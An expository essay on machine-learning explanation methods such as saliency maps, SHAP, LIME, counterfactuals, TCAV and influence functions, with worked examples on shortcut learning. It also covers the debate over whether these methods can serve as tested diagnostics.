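# What Explanation Methods Can and Cannot Diagnose in Machine Learning Models

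## Explanation methods and the questions people ask of them

Machine learning models learn their behaviour from data, and the larger ones contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers that nobody can read as reasons for what the model does. An explanation method takes a trained model, and often one input, and returns information about why the model behaves as it does. This can be a score for each part of the input, a heatmap laid over an image, a sentence about what would have changed a decision, or a ranking of training examples. Most of the methods in common use were introduced between 2013 and 2017. Developers use them to look for bugs, companies use them to justify decisions to customers, and scientists use them to look for patterns in their data.

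Suppose a hospital group acquires a classifier that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and an engineer has to decide whether it is fit for use. She does not know that the classifier relies on a small tag that technicians at one hospital place in the corner of each image, and hardly at all on the lungs. Half the training images came from Hospital A, which tags every image and takes the severe cases, so 90% of its images show pneumonia. The other half came from Hospital B, which tags nothing, and 10% of its images show pneumonia. A classifier that outputs "pneumonia" exactly when it detects the tag is right 90% of the time at both hospitals.

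Engineers usually check a model by holding back a random part of the data during training and measuring accuracy on it. Here the held-back images come from the same two hospitals and carry the tag in the same proportions, so the engineer again measures 90%. That measurement is correct for images like these. At a third hospital, which doesn't tag its images and where 30% of patients have pneumonia, the same classifier outputs "healthy" for everyone, so it is right 70% of the time but misses every patient with pneumonia.

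The tag is a spurious correlation, or shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The numbers above are invented, but the situation is common enough that researchers now plant such tags in test models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a real text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% held-out accuracy, partly by using words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

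No explanation method computes the answer to the broad question of whether a model is fit for use. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Valerie Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) sort the methods by the narrower questions they address, called technical objectives: how much a feature affects a prediction, what small change to the input would alter the prediction, what simple model approximates the complicated one, and which training examples mattered. For the engineer, the relevant narrow question is probably one that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which is whether the output changes when a watermark on an X-ray changes.

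### Local and global scores

A linear model gives the simplest example of a feature score. Its output is $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, and the coefficient $\beta_i$ is a global explanation because it describes how the output depends on feature $i$ for every input. A local explanation concerns one prediction. For a given input, the product $\beta_ix_i$ is a natural score for what feature $i$ contributed. Hugh Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this product implicitly compares the feature's actual value with a baseline of zero, which may have no particular meaning.

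Methods that give each input feature a score of this kind are called feature attribution methods. A neural network has no single coefficient per feature, so each method has to use some other quantity as the score.

### Gradients and heatmaps

The simplest substitute is the slope of the output at the input in hand. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score $S_c(I)$ that a network computes for image $I$ and class $c$, and differentiated it with respect to every pixel at the actual image $I_0$:

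$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The size of each entry of $w$ measures how fast the class score would change if the corresponding pixel changed slightly. A saliency map displays these sizes as a picture, using the largest absolute value over the colour channels at each pixel for colour images. One backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, produces the whole map. On the engineer's X-ray, bright pixels at the tag would mean that small changes there move the pneumonia score more than small changes elsewhere. SmoothGrad, a later variant, averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image.

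A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and the output may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information (a black image, for instance), moves in a straight line to the actual input, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

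$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full difference between the output and the baseline output. In general, integrated gradients add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness.

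Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, score regions instead of single pixels. Their method applies to convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, whose last convolutional layer holds a stack of small maps $A^k$. Each map registers where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each map to get a weight, then adds the maps up with those weights:

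$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

The function ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the heatmap keeps only regions that raise the class score. The heatmap is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, and software then stretches it over the picture. For finer detail, they multiplied it by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level variant of the saliency map that lets only positive signals through on the backward pass.

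### SHAP, worked through by hand

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which takes its rule from game theory. The rule, the Shapley value, divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the features, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the model's average output when one fixes the features in the set $S$ at their actual values and lets the rest vary. With $D$ for the set of all features, the score of feature $i$ is

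$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in average output when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the score is the average change from adding the feature, taken over all joining orders.

Take an invented loan model with two features, which gives each applicant a score out of 100:

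| | No missed payments | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 90 | 40 |
| Low income | 40 | 30 |

If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average output is 50. Consider an applicant with a low income and no missed payments, whose score is 40. The four payoffs are:

- with neither feature fixed, $v=50$;
- with only the low income fixed, $v=(40+30)/2=35$;
- with only the clean payment record fixed, $v=(90+40)/2=65$;
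- with both fixed, $v=40$.

The two features can be added in two orders, each with weight ½. If income is added first, the average output falls from 50 to 35, a change of −15, and adding the payment record then raises it by 5 to 40. If the payment record is added first, the average rises by 15 to 65, and adding income then lowers it to 40, a change of −25. Income's score is therefore $(-15-25)/2=-20$, and the payment record's score is $(5+15)/2=+10$. The scores sum to −10, which is the applicant's output of 40 minus the average output of 50.

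A common way to turn local scores into global ones is to repeat the calculation for all four kinds of applicant and average the sizes of the scores. Here the average is 15 for both income and the payment record, so the model depends equally on the two features overall, although income counted for twice as much with this applicant.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one score per feature, only the Shapley rule has all three of these properties: the scores plus the base value sum to the model's output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls if its contribution grows or stays the same from one model to another. The result leaves open what "letting the rest vary" should mean. One can compare against a single baseline applicant instead of the average one. If the baseline is a high earner who has never missed a payment, the same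 applicant's scores become −50 for income and 0 for the payment record, which sum to the applicant's output of 40 minus the baseline's 90.

Hugh Chen and colleagues describe two more common choices. Marginal Shapley values draw the missing features from the whole population, while conditional ones draw them only from people who share the fixed features. In the loan example, income and payment record are unrelated, so the two give the same result. When features are correlated, the conditional version can give credit to a feature the model never uses, because knowing it helps predict a feature the model does use.

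Completeness also does not determine how to share credit. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a zero baseline and the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley rule gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

The number of terms in the Shapley formula also grows quickly with the number of features. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so practical software samples them, fits a weighted regression (Kernel SHAP), or uses the structure of particular models such as trees.

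### Simple stand-ins near one input

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup classifier, fits a small readable model to the behaviour of the large one around a single input. For an image it works like this. The software cuts the picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each. It gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original, then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are present. The coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks

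$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $g$ a candidate from the family $G$ of simple models, $\pi_x$ the weighting by closeness, $\mathcal L$ the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ under that weighting, and $\Omega$ a penalty for complexity, such as a cap on the number of patches. For text, words take the place of patches. The choice of building blocks limits what the explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro": no list of patches could describe that.

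Anchors, a related method, return a rule instead of scores. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines an anchor as a rule that the input satisfies, paired with the rule's precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as the input being explained. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. If the lender accepts applicants who score at least 60, "low income" is an anchor for the rejected applicant above, with a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%.

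### Changes that would reverse a decision

That applicant may care less about scores than about what to do next. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would change the model's decision: with a high income and the same payment record, the score would have been 90 and the lender would have accepted. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements partly because they require no account of the model's internals. To find one, they search for an altered input $x'$ whose output is close to the desired value $y'$ while $x'$ stays close to the original $x$:

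$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The procedure raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. The resulting counterfactual depends a good deal on the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance test score and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3, plain squared distance produced a counterfactual grade average of 8.4. They preferred to sum the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. With this distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the test score rose to 34.9.

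A single decision usually has several counterfactuals. For one black student, some of them changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the prediction is independent of race, because each counterfactual shows only some of the dependencies.

### Concepts and training examples

Pixels and patches are awkward units for a person who wants to know about "stripes" or "hospital tags". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept by collecting examples of it, about 30 images in some of their experiments. Their method, TCAV, feeds these images and a set of random ones through the network, records the activations (the intermediate numbers) at a chosen layer $l$, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups.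 The direction perpendicular to the boundary, $v_C^l$, represents the concept $C$. For one image $x$ of class $k$, the sensitivity is the slope of the class score $h_{l,k}$ along that direction, and the TCAV score is the fraction of images in the class for which it is positive:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l,\qquad \mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k:S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

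Here $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $l$, and $X_k$ for the set of images labelled $k$. The score is a global explanation because it describes a whole class with one number. Any set of images yields some direction, meaningful or not, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from one half. The engineer could use TCAV on the tag if she already suspected it and had pictures of it.

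Training-point ranking goes back further, to the data behind the model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to know how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model once per example costs too much, so they estimated the effect from a formula in statistics. For a training example $z$, a test case $z_{\text{test}}$, and trained parameters $\hat\theta$,

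$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of error, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that a negative value means giving $z$ more weight would lower the error on the test case, while a positive value means it would raise the error. Influence is different from resemblance. For example, Koh and Liang found a training image of a handwritten 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7.

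The derivation assumes a model trained to a single best solution. Large networks are not trained that far, and later work uses approximations to $H$ for them. According to *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), most modern methods of this kind still build on influence functions. The engineer would get a list of old X-rays, perhaps with the same tag in the corner of each.

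### Models that a person can follow

All of these are post-hoc explanations, computed after training for a model that was not designed to be understood. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose structure lets a person follow how it computes its output. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a software package that offers both post-hoc methods and inherently interpretable models, which it calls "glassbox" models.

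A scorecard is the plainest kind: a short list of conditions, each worth a few whole points, which the user adds up and compares with a threshold. A small decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A generalized additive model gives every feature its own curve and adds the results. *DNAMite* (2024) writes it as

$$f(X)=\beta_0+f_1(X_1)+\dots+f_p(X_p)$$

and a reader can inspect it by looking at $p$ plots. The loan model above does not fit this form. A high income is worth 50 points to an applicant with a clean record and only 10 to one with missed payments, so the model needs an extra term for the pair of features, which some additive models allow.

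Plotting a curve for each input is impractical for images, because no one can read a curve for every pixel. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts a set of named concepts from the image, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) uses this design to grade the severity of osteoarthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale. Developers can train the two stages separately or together, as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes. A radiologist who disagrees with a predicted concept can correct it and see how the grade changes.

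Valerie Chen and colleagues hold that interpretable models answer the same narrow questions as post-hoc methods and should face the same tests, though whether one ought to prefer them is a matter of dispute. Part of that dispute turns on how many good models a dataset allows. The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models often reach about the same minimum error on the same data, and named this the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set collects those models. If $f^*$ is the best model in a family $\mathcal F$, $L$ its error and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance, then

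$$R_\varepsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F: L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

Researchers adjust the definition to their purposes. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that some measure error on the training data and others on unseen data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that members of the set can differ in the features they use, their predictions for individual people and their fairness. D'Amour's *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) stresses that models with indistinguishable held-out accuracy may process the data in substantially different ways. In the X-ray example, a classifier that examined the lungs and was right on 90% of the images from hospitals A and B would belong to the same Rashomon set as the classifier that detects the tag.

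## The charge that claims outrun evidence, and the proposal to treat explanations as diagnostics

By 2016 many papers described their models or methods as interpretable, but few defined the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considered whether everyone agreed on the meaning but nobody had written it down, or whether the term had no settled meaning, which would make claims that relied on it "quasi-scientific". After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the term had no settled meaning.

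Researchers gave at least five reasons for wanting interpretability: grounds for trusting a model, clues about causes, assurance that a model would keep working in new conditions, more information for a human decision-maker than a bare prediction, and a check on fairness. One method is unlikely to serve all of these, and trust alone can mean several things. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, an accuracy test supplies it and an explanation is unnecessary. If it means being comfortable with handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. A model that errs only where people also err can replace them without reducing accuracy, but one that errs on cases people find easy may need a supervisor, even if it makes no more errors in total.

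Lipton did find a motive common to requests for interpretation. The standard scores use only a model's predictions and the correct labels, so a person who asks for an interpretation on top of a good score must want something that the score leaves out. The engineer with the X-ray classifier is in this position. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives a smaller example, a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that labels everything orange a basketball does well on held-out images from that dataset.

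The properties that supposedly make a model interpretable vary as much as the motives. "Transparent" can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part of the model has a plain meaning, or that the training procedure provably reaches a single solution. A linear model with thousands of features fails the first test, and one with heavily engineered inputs fails the second. So the popular claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not holds only under some definitions. Even a single coefficient can mislead, because the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age or a weak immune system.

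Lipton worries that researchers may tune post-hoc explanations until people like them, and end up with explanations that are plausible but wrong. To guard against this, a paper that offers post-hoc explanations should set a clear objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it.

Few explainable AI papers seem to test their explanations with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people took part in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, ran a human study of some kind. The figure is rough because some of the papers may make no claim about human understanding, and a keyword search can miss studies that describe their participants in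 other words. Even if the true share were ten times as high, more than 90% of the papers would lack such a study.

### Whether interpretability is the right goal

Lipton wanted researchers to say what they mean by interpretability. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that they should be aiming for it at all. People usually want an interpretable model for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and Krishnan argues that treating interpretability as the problem rules out other solutions in advance. A lender worried about discrimination could compare rejection rates and later default rates across groups without explaining any decisions.

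Krishnan also separates causes from justifications. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing *Against Interpretability*, quotes its comparison with a person who is asked the reason for an answer and gives "an account of how their neurons are firing". The account may be correct, but it gives no reason to accept the answer. Krishnan does not go so far as to recommend that the field abandon the concept of interpretability.

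Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) offer a reply to this in an earlier paper, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that people need explanations when they cannot state their goals completely enough to test them directly. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or every way in which a loan model might discriminate. One of their examples is gender bias in word embeddings (the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words), which nobody put there on purpose and researchers noticed only afterwards. They see no need for explanations where a problem is well studied, as in sorting mail by postal code.

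This narrows the disagreement to the groups that the lender overlooked. Comparing rejection rates works for the groups it thought to compare. Explanations are supposed to help with the rest, but that benefit is the hardest to test.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that an evaluation should match the claim it tests, and they distinguish three levels of evaluation. An application-grounded evaluation gives explanations to people who do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they do it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing any improvement with the improvement from explanations written by other people. A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that lay people can do, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation, or choosing the better of two explanations. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves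 no people and scores explanations with a formula, for example one based on how few features they use.

The last level requires the fewest resources, but it depends on work at the other two. A method that produces shorter lists of rules is an improvement only if someone has shown that people do better with shorter lists. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend evaluating with formulas mainly for types of model that human experiments have already validated, although they also allow it for immature methods and when experiments on people would be unethical.

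### Explanations as diagnostics

Valerie Chen, Jeffrey Li, Joon Sik Kim, Gregory Plumb and Ameet Talwalkar, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, built on these criticisms to propose that explanation methods be treated as diagnostics. They published the proposal as a paper in 2021, in ACM Queue later that year, and in Communications of the ACM in August 2022. They accept that existing methods provide only narrow facts about a model, but point out that doctors routinely work with narrow facts. An X-ray can show a broken bone and a heart-rate monitor an irregular rhythm, though neither lets a doctor understand a patient's health in general. They argue that explanation methods should likewise be used for well-defined problems, alongside older statistical tools such as error bars and outlier tests, which come with clearer guidance on when to use them. Chen and colleagues call a method a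 potential diagnostic until someone has tested it rigorously for a particular purpose.

The proposal has two sides, with methods on one and uses on the other. The methods fall under the four narrow questions already mentioned, and each question leaves details for the researcher to settle:

| Kind of method | Question | What the researcher has to specify | Typical proxy metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How does the presence or absence of a feature affect the prediction? | The meaning of "importance" and the baseline input | Change in the output when one alters the features with high scores |
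| Counterfactual | What low-cost change would produce the desired prediction? | The measure of cost | How often the change does alter the prediction |
| Approximation | What simple function behaves like the model in some region? | The region and the family of simple functions | Accuracy of the imitation in the region, or the number of cases it covers |
| Sample importance | Which training examples influenced the model most? | Differs from method to method | Success at finding corrupted training examples in simulations |

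Each question has a local and a global version, making eight technical objectives. For example, LIME is a local approximation, while a shallow decision tree that imitates an entire neural network is a global one. A global counterfactual is a single change that applies to a whole group of points. In biology, it can identify the genes whose activity distinguishes one cluster of cells from another.

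People mostly describe the uses of explanation methods as broad goals, such as debugging, trust, scientific discovery or recourse (telling rejected applicants what they could change). Chen and colleagues consider these too broad to test, because each contains several technical problems in many practical settings, and a method that helps with one may be useless for another. They ask for target use cases, which are real tasks stated precisely enough that one can measure success. Unlike a technical objective, a target use case is usually hard to optimise directly. One can check whether a method helped somebody find a certain kind of bug, but it is much less obvious how to write that as a formula for the method to maximise. Their diagram of the field shows a cloud between the objectives and the uses, because few links between the two are well established.

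### The tennis racket

To create such links, they propose that researchers work with the people who need the explanations, in three steps: define the problem, select methods, and evaluate them. Their example throughout is a data scientist who wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs.

"Debugging" covers several problems, including bad behaviour on unusual inputs and reliance on spurious correlations. The data scientist tells a researcher that the suspected problem is a spurious correlation. To predict that a picture contains a tennis racket, the model may be relying on the presence of a person and very little on the racket itself. The two narrow the use case again, to pairs of objects that tend to appear together. Pairs that rarely appear together would be a different use case, because few photographs contain both objects and it is harder to tell whether the model's output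 depends on the second one.

Before selecting an explanation method, the team should show that simpler checks fail. This requirement matters because Bansal and colleagues found that just showing users the model's confidence was competitive with explanations. If an explanation still seems necessary, the team looks for the technical objective closest to the use case. They reject approximations because a simple function of the pixels is unlikely to match the model or mean much to people. Feature attribution looks more promising, since a picture of what is important to the model's output might reveal the person in the image. They pick Grad-CAM and also propose a new counterfactual method, which finds the patches that would have to change for the output to go from "tennis racket" to "no tennis racket". They display those patches as a heatmap, assuming that the patches that change most are also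 the most important, which the counterfactual method does not guarantee.

The evaluation starts with automatic checks that each method meets its technical aim. For the counterfactual method, the team verifies that the explanations correctly identify the effect of a patch being present or absent. The team then runs a simulation. It builds some datasets in which two objects artificially appear together and others in which they don't, trains models on them, and confirms which models learned the shortcut. It scores each explanation by how much weight it puts on the irrelevant object, and measures how well the scores match what the models learned. (In 2022, Valerie Chen and other colleagues developed this kind of test into SimEvals, which use a trained model as the simulated user.) Finally, real data scientists receive explanations for several models and say which ones rely on the shortcut. Because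 the team knows the right answers, it can count how often each method leads people to them.

Chen and colleagues propose a standard and a procedure for meeting it. They report no new experiment, so their work contains no evidence that Grad-CAM or any other method would pass.

### Faithfulness, usefulness and misreading

The automatic checks in the example measure faithfulness, and the study with data scientists measures usefulness. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers often confuse the two, claiming that a method helps people but testing whether it describes the model well. A heatmap could be perfectly faithful and still not help people find the shortcut, for instance if they overlook the bright area around the player or mistake it for part of the racket. It makes sense to check faithfulness first because doing so takes few resources. But a good score is evidence of usefulness in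 real tasks only after somebody has shown that the score correlates with success at the task.

A faithfulness test can also be unfair. Methods naturally do well on the metric they optimise, and a comparison can ignore what one of them gives up. For example, an additive model may imitate a complicated model more closely than a linear model does, but it is also harder to read.

Another mistake is to interpret a method built for one objective as if it were built for another. SHAP scores, for example, can be mistaken for slopes because they look like the coefficients of a linear model. In the loan model from the previous section, the applicant with a low income and no missed payments had an output of 40, and income had a SHAP score of −20. Someone who takes this to mean that the low income lowered the output by 20 points would expect a high income to bring the output to 60, just enough for acceptance.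 A high income actually brings it to 90. The score of −20 is a correct average, but it does not predict what happens when this applicant's income rises.

The reverse mistake is to read slopes as importance. People commonly use a saliency map to see which parts of an image matter most, which depends on what would happen if those parts were absent. A slope can't measure this where the output has levelled off, as in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues.

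Chen and colleagues describe other conversions that can fail. A counterfactual found on a simple stand-in for the model may not reverse the model's own decision. Resetting the most important features to their baseline values may produce a counterfactual that is very distant or unrealistic. They allow such conversions, and their own racket example includes one, but they ask researchers to state and test the assumption involved.

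### What a study costs, and whether its result carries over

If every pairing of a method with a target use case needs its own study, the number of studies could become enormous. Doshi-Velez and Kim anticipated this problem and imagined a table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and each method's performance on each task in the cells. One cell might record how well a decision tree with fewer than four levels helps doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. If enough cells were filled, statistical techniques like those used to recommend films could predict the rest. They suspect that tasks would group by how much time the user has, how expert the user is, whether the question is local or global, and which part of the problem is incompletely specified. They admit that filling the table would be expensive.

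*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of the effort a few cells require. The team, which included Valerie Chen and Talwalkar, worked with an online merchant whose model scores transactions for fraud risk and passes the uncertain ones to human analysts. Three professional analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions, which used different combinations of data, model score and explanations. Based on the average times in the paper, the 3,500 decisions took at most about 60 hours, a manageable amount. The main constraint was the number of analysts. With only three, the researchers could not give different people different conditions, so everyone went through the stages in the same order and may have improved along the way.

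The findings suggest that results from one study may not carry over to another. Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had tested the same three explanation methods with the same merchant and analysts, and had credited the explanations with a significant gain in accuracy. Half of their sample was fraudulent, and they treated all errors as equal. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague as they do at work, and measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions. By that measure, no explanation method improved on the model's score alone, and two of the three made the analysts significantly slower. Explanations made of randomly chosen features did about as well as the real ones.

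The second team changed several things at once, so it's unclear which change removed the benefit. Still, the two studies suggest that "helping analysts detect fraud" was still too loose a description of the use case, because it left out how common fraud is and what each kind of error costs. That supports Chen and colleagues' demand for precision, but it also means the table of tasks and methods has to be much larger than it looked.

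A cheap test can at least eliminate some studies beforehand. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat the task as a choice of action $a$ when the true state $s$ is unknown, with a payoff $u(a,s)$. They compare the best average payoff for someone who knows only how common each state is with the best average payoff for an ideal reasoner who also sees the features $X$ of each case:

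$$R_\varnothing=\max_a\,\mathbb E[u(a,s)],\qquad R_X=\mathbb E_X\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb E[u(a,s)\mid X]\Big],\qquad \Delta=R_X-R_\varnothing$$

An explanation method computes its output from the features and the prediction, so an ideal reasoner who has both learns nothing more from the explanation. The explanation may still help people use information they would otherwise miss, but they cannot beat $R_X$ unless they know something that the features leave out. Suppose 95% of borrowers repay and the payoff is the share of correct decisions. Approving everyone scores 0.95. If an ideal reader of the files would score 0.96, then $\Delta$ is 0.01 and a trial of explanations is probably a waste of money. Loan officers who score below 0.95 could improve by more than 0.01, but telling them the repayment rate would give them most of that improvement.

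Guo and colleagues add a second check, on how much of the available information people already use without help. They applied both checks to two earlier experiments. Participants who judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive had captured only about a fifth of the possible gain on their own, and real explanations raised their accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with the content of the explanations. In the other experiment, where participants judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations had little to add to what participants already used, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. The checks were applied in hindsight, after both experiments were over. A researcher can use them to find out that there is room for improvement, but still needs a trial to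 find out whether a given method provides it.

### Faults that nobody specified

A harder objection is that somebody can write down a target use case such as "detect whether the model relies on a person to recognise a racket" only if they already suspect that the model does this. A method that passes that test has shown that it can confirm a suspicion, but the engineer at the beginning doesn't know that the hospital tag exists, so couldn't have written a test for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations mainly because there are faults that nobody has thought to list.

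To partly test whether explanations help people find faults they don't already suspect, researchers can plant a fault in a model, tell the participants nothing about it, and measure how often they discover it. This fits within Chen and colleagues' framework, since the testers know the right answer and can score every attempt. But testers can only plant kinds of fault they have thought of, and success with planted tags and backgrounds may not extend to other kinds. I don't see how any test with known answers could remove this limit completely.

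Still, this isn't a reason to trust untested methods. A method that fails to reveal faults its testers chose is unlikely to reveal stranger ones. Some checks that don't use explanations can also detect a fault that nobody has named. Testing the classifier on images from the third hospital would show the engineer that it misses the sick patients there. That is enough to stop her from using it, even if she never learns about the tag.

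### From the model to the world

Scientists often want to learn about the subject of the data and use the model only as a tool. A biologist may train a network to predict a disease and then look at its explanations for clues about the mechanism. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, noted in passing that "explanation" in this field means an account of how a model works, not how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, extend the point, arguing that better models and better explanations would not close the gap between explaining the model and explaining the world.

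The argument starts from two comparisons. One establishes that a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens in the world, and that an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism that produces those outcomes in the world, so passing both, even perfectly, doesn't show that the model works as the world does.

Their first case is a set of networks that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the edges of the images and the markers that show which side of the body is which. The networks did rely on the markers, since swapping them between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps displayed the markers in the same way as cloudy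 areas of the lungs, so the researchers needed other knowledge to tell that the markers were an accident of data collection and the cloudy areas a sign of disease.

In the second case, testing the model at new hospitals doesn't help. Suppose that at every hospital available for testing, sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones for the X-ray. A model that relies on posture and one that relies on the lungs then make identical predictions on all the available data, so no accuracy test can tell them apart. Doing so requires an X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. Getting that image means editing an existing one or finding a ward that positions everyone alike, and both require prior knowledge of the disease or of how hospitals take X-rays.

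In the third case, no feature is misleading. The model's outputs match the world on every possible input, but the model may compute them by a different process from the one that operates in the world. For example, one computer program might add the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, while another computes $n(n+1)/2$. Their outputs are always the same, but an accurate description of how the second program works would be false of the first.

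One possible response is to build known causes into the model from the start, so that it can only learn mechanisms of the right form. Oh and Jin grant that a faithful explanation would then describe something real. But the knowledge of those causes came from the scientist who imposed the constraint, not from reliability or faithfulness.

I find the argument convincing as far as it goes, and its conclusion is fairly mild. Explanations can still suggest hypotheses, provided that theory, other evidence or an experiment supports them. Oh and Jin acknowledge that scientists do not normally publish a claim about a mechanism based on an attribution alone. They list applications in fields from neuroscience to sociology, but they don't count how many of those claim a mechanism on that basis.

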